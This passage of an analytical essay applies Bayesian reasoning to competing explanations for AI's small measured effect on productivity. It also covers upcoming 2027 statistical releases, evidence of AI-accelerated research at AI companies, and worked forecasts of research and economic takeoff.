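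The percentages also depend on the assumption that exactly one of the four explanations is right. Adding bottlenecks or rivalry between firms as another explanation would lower all four percentages, but it wouldn't change the odds between any two of the original explanations.

#### Breaking the tie

With the original figures, the reliability and diffusion-lag explanations are tied because each observation was equally probable under both, and more evidence of that kind would leave them tied. Observing what happens when a firm switches to a more reliable model could separate them, because the switch leaves the firm's organisation unchanged.

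Suppose a group of firms switches to a model that makes a tenth as many errors. Researchers decide beforehand to count the result as a rise if output per hour on the affected work goes up by at least 10% within three months. The probabilities are again illustrative.

| | Overstated capability | Reliability threshold | Diffusion lag | Measurement failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 20% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
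| Probability of a rise | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| If output rises | 6% | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| If it doesn't | 27% | 21% | 41% | 11% |

If one outcome would make an explanation more likely, the other must make it less likely, so anyone who expects to become more confident in it either way has made a mistake. On these figures, the chance of a rise is 34%, and the probability of the reliability explanation would be 60% after a rise and 21% otherwise. The weighted average, 0.34 × 60% + 0.66 × 21%, is about 34%, the same as the explanation's starting probability.

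### A calendar for 2027

Official statistics will provide several chances to do this in 2027. The dates for the national accounts come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) *Release Schedule*, and the February productivity date comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Where an agency's date isn't available, the table uses the month of the last release. The thresholds are suggestions.

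| When | Release | Result that would shift the odds | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February, then about May, August and November | Labour productivity | Growth of 3.5% or more over four quarters | Away from overstated capability |
| 5 February | Payroll benchmark | An upward revision of 2% or more to information-sector jobs | Towards overstated capability or diffusion lag |
| About March | National TFP for 2026 | Growth of 2% or more | Away from overstated capability |
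| Spring, if the Census Bureau repeats it | AI supplement to the business survey | AI in more business functions, but still only helping people | Towards diffusion lag |
| 30 September | Probable annual update of the national accounts | Growth half a point higher, mainly in industries that use AI heavily | Towards measurement failure |
| Every two weeks | Share of firms using AI | 28% or less in early November | Towards overstated capability |
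| From January, April, July and October | Company earnings | Heavy users' margins up two points on similar light users' | Away from overstated capability and measurement failure |
| About November | Industry TFP for 2026 | Heavy users of AI ahead by 1.8 points or more | Away from overstated capability |

Any of these dates could slip. After the 2025 government shutdown, BEA (2026) moved its first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP from 29 January to 20 February.

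#### Productivity and payrolls

The February productivity release will get a lot of attention but probably won't change the odds of the competing explanations. Because growth was slow in the first half of 2026, fourth-quarter growth would have to be 6.9% for the year to reach 3.5%. If it is 2.5%, growth over the year will be 2.4%, the same as now. Later releases are more likely to show growth reaching 3.5%. Even then, the odds should change only modestly, because productivity can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI.

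The payroll benchmark, the yearly correction to the employment figures, could matter more. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates that the coming revision will lower total employment by only 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, but raise information-sector employment by 87,000, or 3.0%. The final figures come with the January jobs report, which Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists for 5 February.

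That could undercut the 13.7% rise in the sector's output per worker, which was 6 points above its usual growth. If the sector had 3% more workers than the survey showed and the output estimate is unchanged, output per worker rose only 10.4% (1.137/1.03 − 1). That would remove more than half of the excess over usual growth, which is some of the best evidence in the official statistics that AI is raising productivity anywhere.

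#### TFP and the national accounts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that national TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, to 0.8%. TFP growth of 2% would be double the average since 2019, and buying equipment alone couldn't produce it.

If industries vary as much as they did in 2024, the gap between heavy and light users of AI has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The threshold for a single year's gap is therefore roughly 1.8 points, or two standard errors, for it to be distinguishable from noise.

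An annual update of the national accounts replaces early estimates with fuller data. If it raised growth mainly in industries that use AI heavily, that would suggest statisticians had been missing output where the measurement-failure explanation predicts. The support would be limited, because the update won't add the hours that firms spend on reorganisation. BEA's schedule doesn't list an update on 30 September 2027, but BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave 30 September as the start date of the 2026 update. National and industry figures came out together that day for the first time, which makes it easier to see which industries a revision comes from.

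#### Surveys and earnings

If the share of American firms using AI stays on the S-curve described earlier, it will rise from about 25% in the autumn of 2026 to about 35% in November 2027. A share of 28% or less would mean that adoption had nearly stalled, as we would expect if AI's capabilities had been overstated. A share of 35% would count against that explanation but would not separate the other two, reliability and diffusion lag.

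The longer AI supplement could help break that tie. The Census Bureau collected the last one between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026 and had published it by 7 May, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). If the share of AI-using firms that use it in three or fewer business functions falls from 57% to below 50%, while the share that use it only to help people stays near 66%, firms are using the same kind of help in more functions, as one would expect from diffusion lag. If the second share drops sharply while the first hardly changes, firms are letting AI take over work it used to assist with, which would suggest it had crossed the reliability threshold for that work.

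Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a proposal to repeat the supplement and to add regular questions about AI's effect on a firm's total employees and on its new employees. The questions on new employees could show whether hiring falls before layoffs begin. But only firms that report using AI would be asked these questions, so the survey would miss hiring freezes at firms that expect to use AI but do not yet. Each business answers once every 12 weeks and consecutive releases cover different firms, so it is better to compare results 12 weeks apart than from one release to the next.

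Company earnings are useful evidence only when the companies are sorted by how much they use AI. National profit figures can't replace that sorting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% over the past year, but those corporations include Nvidia and Microsoft, which profit from selling AI. The two-point threshold is deliberately high because the time that workers say AI saves them could raise a typical firm's margin by at most 0.7 points, and an ordinary good year could raise it by as much.

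### How the exercise goes wrong

#### Explanations that fit any result

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000, but unemployment dipped to 4.0%. Rainey (2026) describes reactions ranging from celebration to alarm in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that the economy can't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants one has one.

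That argument has some basis, since the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, but it needs a result that would count against it. If employers were competing for scarce workers, wage growth should have been speeding up, but hourly wages had risen only 3.0% in a year in which prices rose 3.7%.

The payroll surprise was also too small to be strong evidence for any explanation. The gap between the forecast and the result was 96,000 jobs, and BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) explains that a monthly change has to be about 122,000 to be statistically significant. BLS also revised its September estimate from 29,000 to 60,000 and then to 3,000 in successive reports.

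Believers in diffusion lag can likewise read a year of flat productivity as reorganisation in progress and a good year as reorganisation producing results. Writing down the probability of each outcome beforehand prevents this, because the two probabilities can't both be high.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

In the third quarter of 2026, productivity jumped, unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) fell, and labour's share of output hit a record low. All three measures depend on BEA's estimate of output, so they are not three independent signs that AI is replacing workers. When BEA raised that estimate, productivity growth rose and the fall in unit labour costs grew from 0.7% to 2.0%.

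Payroll revisions can be even more misleading. According to BLS (2026), the benchmark published in February 2026 removed 861,000 jobs, or 0.5% of the total, compared with an average revision of 0.2% over the previous ten years. Removing those jobs also raised measured productivity, so a reader could have mistaken one correction for two separate signs of automation, weaker employment and stronger productivity. BLS's *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026) gives the benchmark as one of two reasons for revising the 2024 industry TFP estimates.

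Double counting evidence has a large effect on the odds. Apollo's chart of flat margins was in the news in both July and October, based on largely the same quarters. Someone who applied the illustrative probabilities for flat margins both times would cut the probability of measurement failure from 12% to 5% despite learning little new. The second update has to use the probability of the October figures given the July ones, which is close to 1 under every explanation.

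#### Thresholds chosen afterwards

Anyone who chooses an industry after seeing the data can find one that fits their explanation. BLS's *News Releases* show that in 2025 labour productivity rose in 15 of 30 service industries, 35 of 46 trade industries, and 41 of 85 manufacturing and mining industries. Even if AI has no effect, running a test with a 5% false-alarm rate in each of 19 independent industries gives a 1 − 0.95^19 = 62% chance of at least one "significant" result.

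Forecasters should also specify which estimate counts, because a revision can move a figure across the threshold. BLS's *Schedule of Releases and Revisions for Productivity Program* lists the 2025 revisions about a month after each first estimate. Productivity growth for the last quarter of 2025 was first estimated at 2.8%, but RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps Much Less Than Previously Estimated In Q4* reports that the first revision lowered it to 1.8%. With a threshold of 2%, that revision would have reversed the result.

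### When industries have different explanations

All the calculations so far are meant to find one explanation for the whole economy. Software and health care could easily have different ones, because a programmer can test code in seconds, while a doctor who trusts a wrong dose from an AI may kill a patient.

Suppose researchers find that software firms deliver far more customer-requested features per hour, but official real output grows hardly any faster. Suppose they also find that hospitals use AI to draft notes and treatment plans, but clinicians spend most of the time saved checking every line. The illustrative table gives the explanations equal starting odds in each industry.

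| | Overstated capability | Reliability threshold | Diffusion lag | Measurement failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the software finding | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Software alone | 9% | 18% | 9% | 64% |
| Probability of the hospital finding | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Health care alone | 14% | 57% | 21% | 7% |
| One explanation forced on both | 7% | 57% | 11% | 25% |

Considered sector by sector, the evidence favours measurement failure as the explanation in software and the reliability threshold in health care. An analyst who assumes that both sectors share one explanation would multiply the two rows of probabilities and conclude that reliability is the obstacle in both, even though it has only an 18% chance of being the correct explanation for software.

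If the two industries can have different explanations, and those explanations are independent, the probability that measurement failure explains the small measured impact in software and unreliability explains it in health care is 0.64 × 0.57 = 36%. The probability that unreliability explains it in both is 10%.

The mistake would matter because the two industries need different remedies. A better price index would reveal missing software output, but hospitals would need a more dependable model or a cheaper way to check its work. If software produced a quarter of the two industries' combined output, and its true productivity growth was 12% but the statistics showed 4%, the combined growth rate would be 2 points too low. Adding 2 points to each industry's growth rate would then credit hospitals with a gain they hadn't made.

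Real payroll data show that a total can hide opposite changes in different sectors. Health care added an average of 31,000 jobs a month in the year before October 2026, about two thirds of all payroll growth, while the information sector lost jobs. The preliminary benchmark narrows the gap between them by raising employment in information by 3.0% and lowering it in private education and health services by 0.3%. These two revisions nearly cancel in the national total.

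## Applying the result to takeoff forecasts

People use "takeoff" for two different events. In a research takeoff, AI speeds up AI research so much that a few companies' models improve far faster than before. In an economic takeoff, the whole economy's output grows far faster than before. A few thousand people at a handful of companies could bring about a research takeoff, but an economic takeoff also requires hospitals, builders and shops to change how they work.

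If AI's capability is overstated, both are less likely. An AI that can't do most paid work will probably struggle to run a research programme too, and customers who get little from AI will stop paying for the computers that research needs. AI research could be an exception, since much of it is writing and testing code.

If AI is capable but unreliable, both takeoffs are delayed, but a research takeoff could come suddenly. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, a tenfold cut in errors turned an agent that usually failed into one that usually succeeded. An AI company whose agents improved that much could hand most of its experiments over to them within weeks, because its teams use similar tools and their work takes similar effort to check. The rest of the economy would probably change more gradually, because the reliability an agent needs before it is worth using varies widely between jobs.

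Diffusion lag delays an economic takeoff but gives us little information about a research takeoff, because AI companies can use models in their own research without waiting for other organizations, such as hospitals, to approve them. If anything, the diffusion lag explanation makes a research takeoff more likely, since it assumes the models are already good. Someone who accepts it therefore can't use flat productivity figures to argue that a research takeoff is far away.

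If measurement failure is the explanation, an economic takeoff could begin without appearing in the statistics. It couldn't stay hidden for long, because people would notice price falls large enough to hide it. Statisticians could also miss a research takeoff, because the national accounts value a company's in-house research at what it costs. A company that makes twice as much progress on the same budget adds nothing extra to measured output until it sells the results.

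### AI companies as a test site

AI companies are the best place to look for early effects. They have the strongest models, including some they haven't released, and their staff know how to use them. They also don't have to buy the technology from anyone or persuade a sceptical board to try it. If AI doesn't speed up work there, it is unlikely to be doing much in other industries.

METR, which produced the time horizons, looked for such an effect at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

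The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

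METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

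By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model published a month earlier, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's own index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

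In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing changes since the October report. His remark could also be compatible with that report, because new ideas in a field tend to get harder to find. If Google's progress would have slowed by a third without AI, and AI made up the difference, AI would be a major factor even though the pace stayed steady. Either way, an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

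#### What the results imply for the four explanations

A doubling at Anthropic would be strong evidence that AI can do valuable work, at least where the tasks are well specified, but weaker evidence about paid work in general. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how far the findings apply to messier work. Overstated capability could still explain why AI's measured impact has been small among architects and accountants.

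The result doesn't separate the reliability threshold from diffusion lag, because Anthropic differs from an ordinary firm in both respects. Its researchers can easily check code by running it, and they have had years to reorganise their work around AI. Anthropic also has better models than its customers, which is a third possible reason for the difference. Comparing teams within Anthropic would help. If its lawyers and recruiters use the same models and have reorganised just as thoroughly but gain much less than its programmers, the difficulty of checking is a more likely reason than a lag.

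Google's result is hard to explain by diffusion lag. The company has skilled staff, strong models and good reason to use them, so it should have sped up if AI is good enough. Diffusion lag could still be the explanation, because a very large company may be slow to reorganise even around technology it makes itself. The reliability explanation fits better, since people still had to step in on most code changes. A bottleneck elsewhere in the research, such as waiting for computers to run experiments, also fits better.

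Neither result is good evidence for or against measurement failure, because both companies measured benchmark scores and not output in dollars.

The two companies also measured progress with different indexes, so some of the contrast may come from the method. An outside evaluator could settle this by applying one index to both companies' internal models. Each company also has reasons to prefer a particular answer, because a finding of no acceleration keeps a developer below the thresholds in its own safety policy, and talk of self-improvement appeals to investors.

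Anthropic has such a threshold, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Based on the public version of her METR colleagues' assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by July. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

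### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra works this out in steps.

AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose better methods contribute two units of progress in a normal year and extra computing power contributes one. If computing power still contributes one unit, doubling total progress to six requires five units from better methods, 2.5 times as many as before. If the two had contributed equally, better methods would have to contribute three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

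Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

pace of discovery = √(research labour × experiment computing power).

Doubling the pace of research with the same computing power takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

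Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve. That agreement offers only limited reassurance. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

The growth in Anthropic's code output is another clue, but Thomas Kwa of METR shows why it is hard to interpret. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, they could finish at most twice as many projects. If code output more than doubles, that suggests either that the other work is a less strict bottleneck than assumed or that people are writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the right model.

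#### The dispute about computing power

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the speed-up comes from that. Tadepalli uses a formula similar to Cotra's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45.

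If computing power rises in proportion to labour, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives AI a 44% share of the acceleration, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

METR is confident that faster growth in the compute used to train finished models doesn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. However, Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, writes that growth in computing power hasn't accelerated at all. Figures for Anthropic's spending on experiments would resolve the disagreement.

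The answer affects how closely the two takeoffs are linked. If research depends mainly on AI labour, a company could speed it up almost regardless of what its customers do. If research depends just as much on chips, someone has to pay for them, and investors won't keep funding them indefinitely if customers aren't benefiting.

### The opposing forecasts

Dwarkesh Patel's December 2025 essay predicted slow economic change in the near term and explosive growth later. He thought models wouldn't transform the economy while they couldn't learn on the job, which is the overstated-capability explanation. But he expected enormous effects once they could, because millions of copies could work in different jobs and pool what they learned. On his view, today's low productivity figures are very weak evidence about growth after models gain that ability. He also expected human-level learning on the job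 to take years of gradual improvement, so he didn't expect one company to suddenly pull far ahead of the others.

The economic case for explosive growth comes largely from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Their paper *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Normally a country that keeps adding machines runs short of people to use them, so each new machine adds less output. If AI can do people's work, firms can build workers as well as machines. Suppose $100 of AI workers and equipment produces $40 of output a year after replacing whatever wears out, and the owners reinvest half. The stock and its output then grow by 20% a year, with no shortage of people to slow them down.

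Erdil and Besiroglu found such growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted because regulation or some task that AI can't do could still hold growth back. They put much less weight on automated research. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, they argued that better methods depend on experiments and ever more computing power, and they expected AI to transform the economy through broad automation over decades. If they are right, adoption and productivity data are the best place to look for a takeoff. Their argument about growth doesn't depend on dates, but their timetable predates the measurements at Anthropic and looks slow given those results.

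The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects research to advance well ahead of the economy. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

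METR's result was the main reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026. A surprise that large suggests the model was wrong, and they accept this, though they couldn't establish why. They still use a version of it, along with several simpler extrapolations. The methods mostly give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but several start from the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

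Mowshowitz was less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he thought the acceleration had been obvious for some time, but noted that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

#### Does the acceleration feed on itself?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes between AI automating research soon and research then accelerating without limit. He updated strongly towards the first but only moderately towards the second, which requires every part of a loop to be strong enough.

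- Better models have to supply much more research labour. Davidson thinks the past year shows that this link is much stronger than he had believed.
- More labour has to produce more research even if computing power doesn't keep up. A doubling from labour alone would rule out the strictest bottleneck views, which some economists hold. It doesn't rule out a shortage of computing power later on.
- More research has to produce better models. Recent progress suggests this link is slightly stronger than he had thought, but less so if AI labour caused most of the speed-up.

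Takeoff forecasts depend heavily on the strength of the loop. Suppose the pace took a year to double the first time. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, the next three take 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months, so the pace rises another eightfold in a little over 18 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as long as the last, the next one alone takes 18 months. We can't tell which case we are in from a single doubling. METR saw no obvious bottlenecks in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted much of its analysis of them.

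Davidson adds that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop died out. That speedup would matter a great deal for safety, but it would not necessarily cause an economic takeoff.

Most economists expect neither takeoff to show up in national statistics this decade. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, reports that economists expected AI in 2030 to be far more capable than today's, but GDP, total factor productivity and labour force participation to stay close to their historical trends. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, and predicted that in that scenario growth and inequality could rise sharply while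 far fewer people worked.

So economists don't reject that very strong AI would transform the economy. They disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about how likely such AI is by 2030. The survey came out in March, too early to reflect the evidence from Anthropic.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. Most people had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters (highly accurate forecasters) and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

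| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
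| Effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Short-range forecasts did better. Epoch AI found that the median prediction for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%, and was fairly close on most other tests. Aggressive forecasts were sometimes wrong too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario was too cautious on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning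 $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Errors about benchmarks and revenue should be counted separately from errors about the economy, because the economic errors have been small so far. A forecaster who expected weak AI and a flat economy was right about the economy but wrong about the AI, so the correct economic forecast doesn't support the reasoning that connected the two. If the forecaster had known in early 2025 how capable AI would be by now, they might have predicted a larger economic effect, and that prediction would have been wrong.

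People who underestimated benchmark progress should therefore expect faster AI progress from now on, but they shouldn't raise their GDP forecasts by as much. The past eighteen months show that benchmark scores can rise a lot without much change in output.

The revenue error matters little for GDP so far because the amounts are still small. AI revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of American output, so a forecaster who was wrong by a factor of two would have misjudged output by a fraction of a percentage point. But that will soon change if revenue keeps multiplying. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculated that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. At fourfold a year, $100 billion in July 2026 becomes $3 trillion around the end of 2028, equal to a tenth of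 American output, though customers worldwide would be paying it. Unless revenue growth slows sharply within two or three years, the economic effects will become very hard to miss.

### A worked conditional forecast

A forecaster can give each explanation a probability, then estimate how likely a takeoff would be if that explanation were true. The overall chance of a takeoff is the average of those estimates, weighted by the probabilities of the explanations.

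Research takeoff and economic takeoff both need definitions that someone could check later. Suppose a research takeoff means that, before 2031, one company's models improve at least four times as fast as in 2024–25 for a full year. Suppose an economic takeoff means that, before 2036, American output grows by at least 10% in a year. It last grew that fast during the Second World War.

The table starts from one set of illustrative odds in the previous section. The takeoff probabilities are also illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

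| | Overstated capability | Reliability threshold | Diffusion lag | Measurement failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the explanation | 20% | 34% | 34% | 12% | 100% |
| Chance of a research takeoff | 10% | 35% | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Chance of an economic takeoff | 2% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 15% |

The total for a research takeoff is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.34 × 0.35 + 0.34 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.50 ≈ 37%.

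The 25% probability of an economic takeoff, if measurement failure is the right explanation, refers to true output. If official figures have only a 15% chance of showing the takeoff in time, the overall probability falls from 15% to 14%. The 14% is the right probability for a bet that will be settled by official figures.

Suppose that by the end of 2027 an AI matches or beats the professional on at least half the projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from about a sixth in mid-2026. The next table shows the odds after updating by Bayes' rule.

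| | Overstated capability | Reliability threshold | Diffusion lag | Measurement failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching half | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Odds if AI reaches half | 3% | 33% | 47% | 17% |
| Odds if it doesn't | 30% | 34% | 27% | 9% |

With the same takeoff probabilities as before, success raises the chance of a research takeoff from 37% to 44% and the chance of an economic takeoff from 15% to 18%. Failure lowers them to 33% and 14%.

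The changes are modest even though the result would nearly eliminate one of the four explanations. Overstated capability had only a 20% chance to begin with, and the other three don't differ much in what they imply for takeoff. The total also can't go above the highest figure in its row or below the lowest, so even if this reader knew for certain why AI's impact has been small, their estimate of the chance of a research takeoff would still be between 10% and 50%.

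Evidence about research can have a bigger effect because it changes the takeoff probabilities directly. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Google DeepMind too. Suppose also that, whichever explanation is true, this finding is twice as probable if a research takeoff is coming as if it isn't. The odds of a research takeoff then double from about 0.58 to 1.17, so its probability rises from 37% to 54%. The probabilities of the four explanations change only slightly, from 20, 34, 34 and 12% to 16, 34, 37 and 13%.

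The chance of an economic takeoff would rise by less than the chance of a research takeoff. If an economic takeoff has a 30% chance after a research takeoff and a 7% chance without one, its overall chance rises from 15% to 19%. A reader who thinks automated research would quickly produce robots and new medicines would put the 30% figure much higher, and one who expects years of clinical trials and building permits would put it lower.
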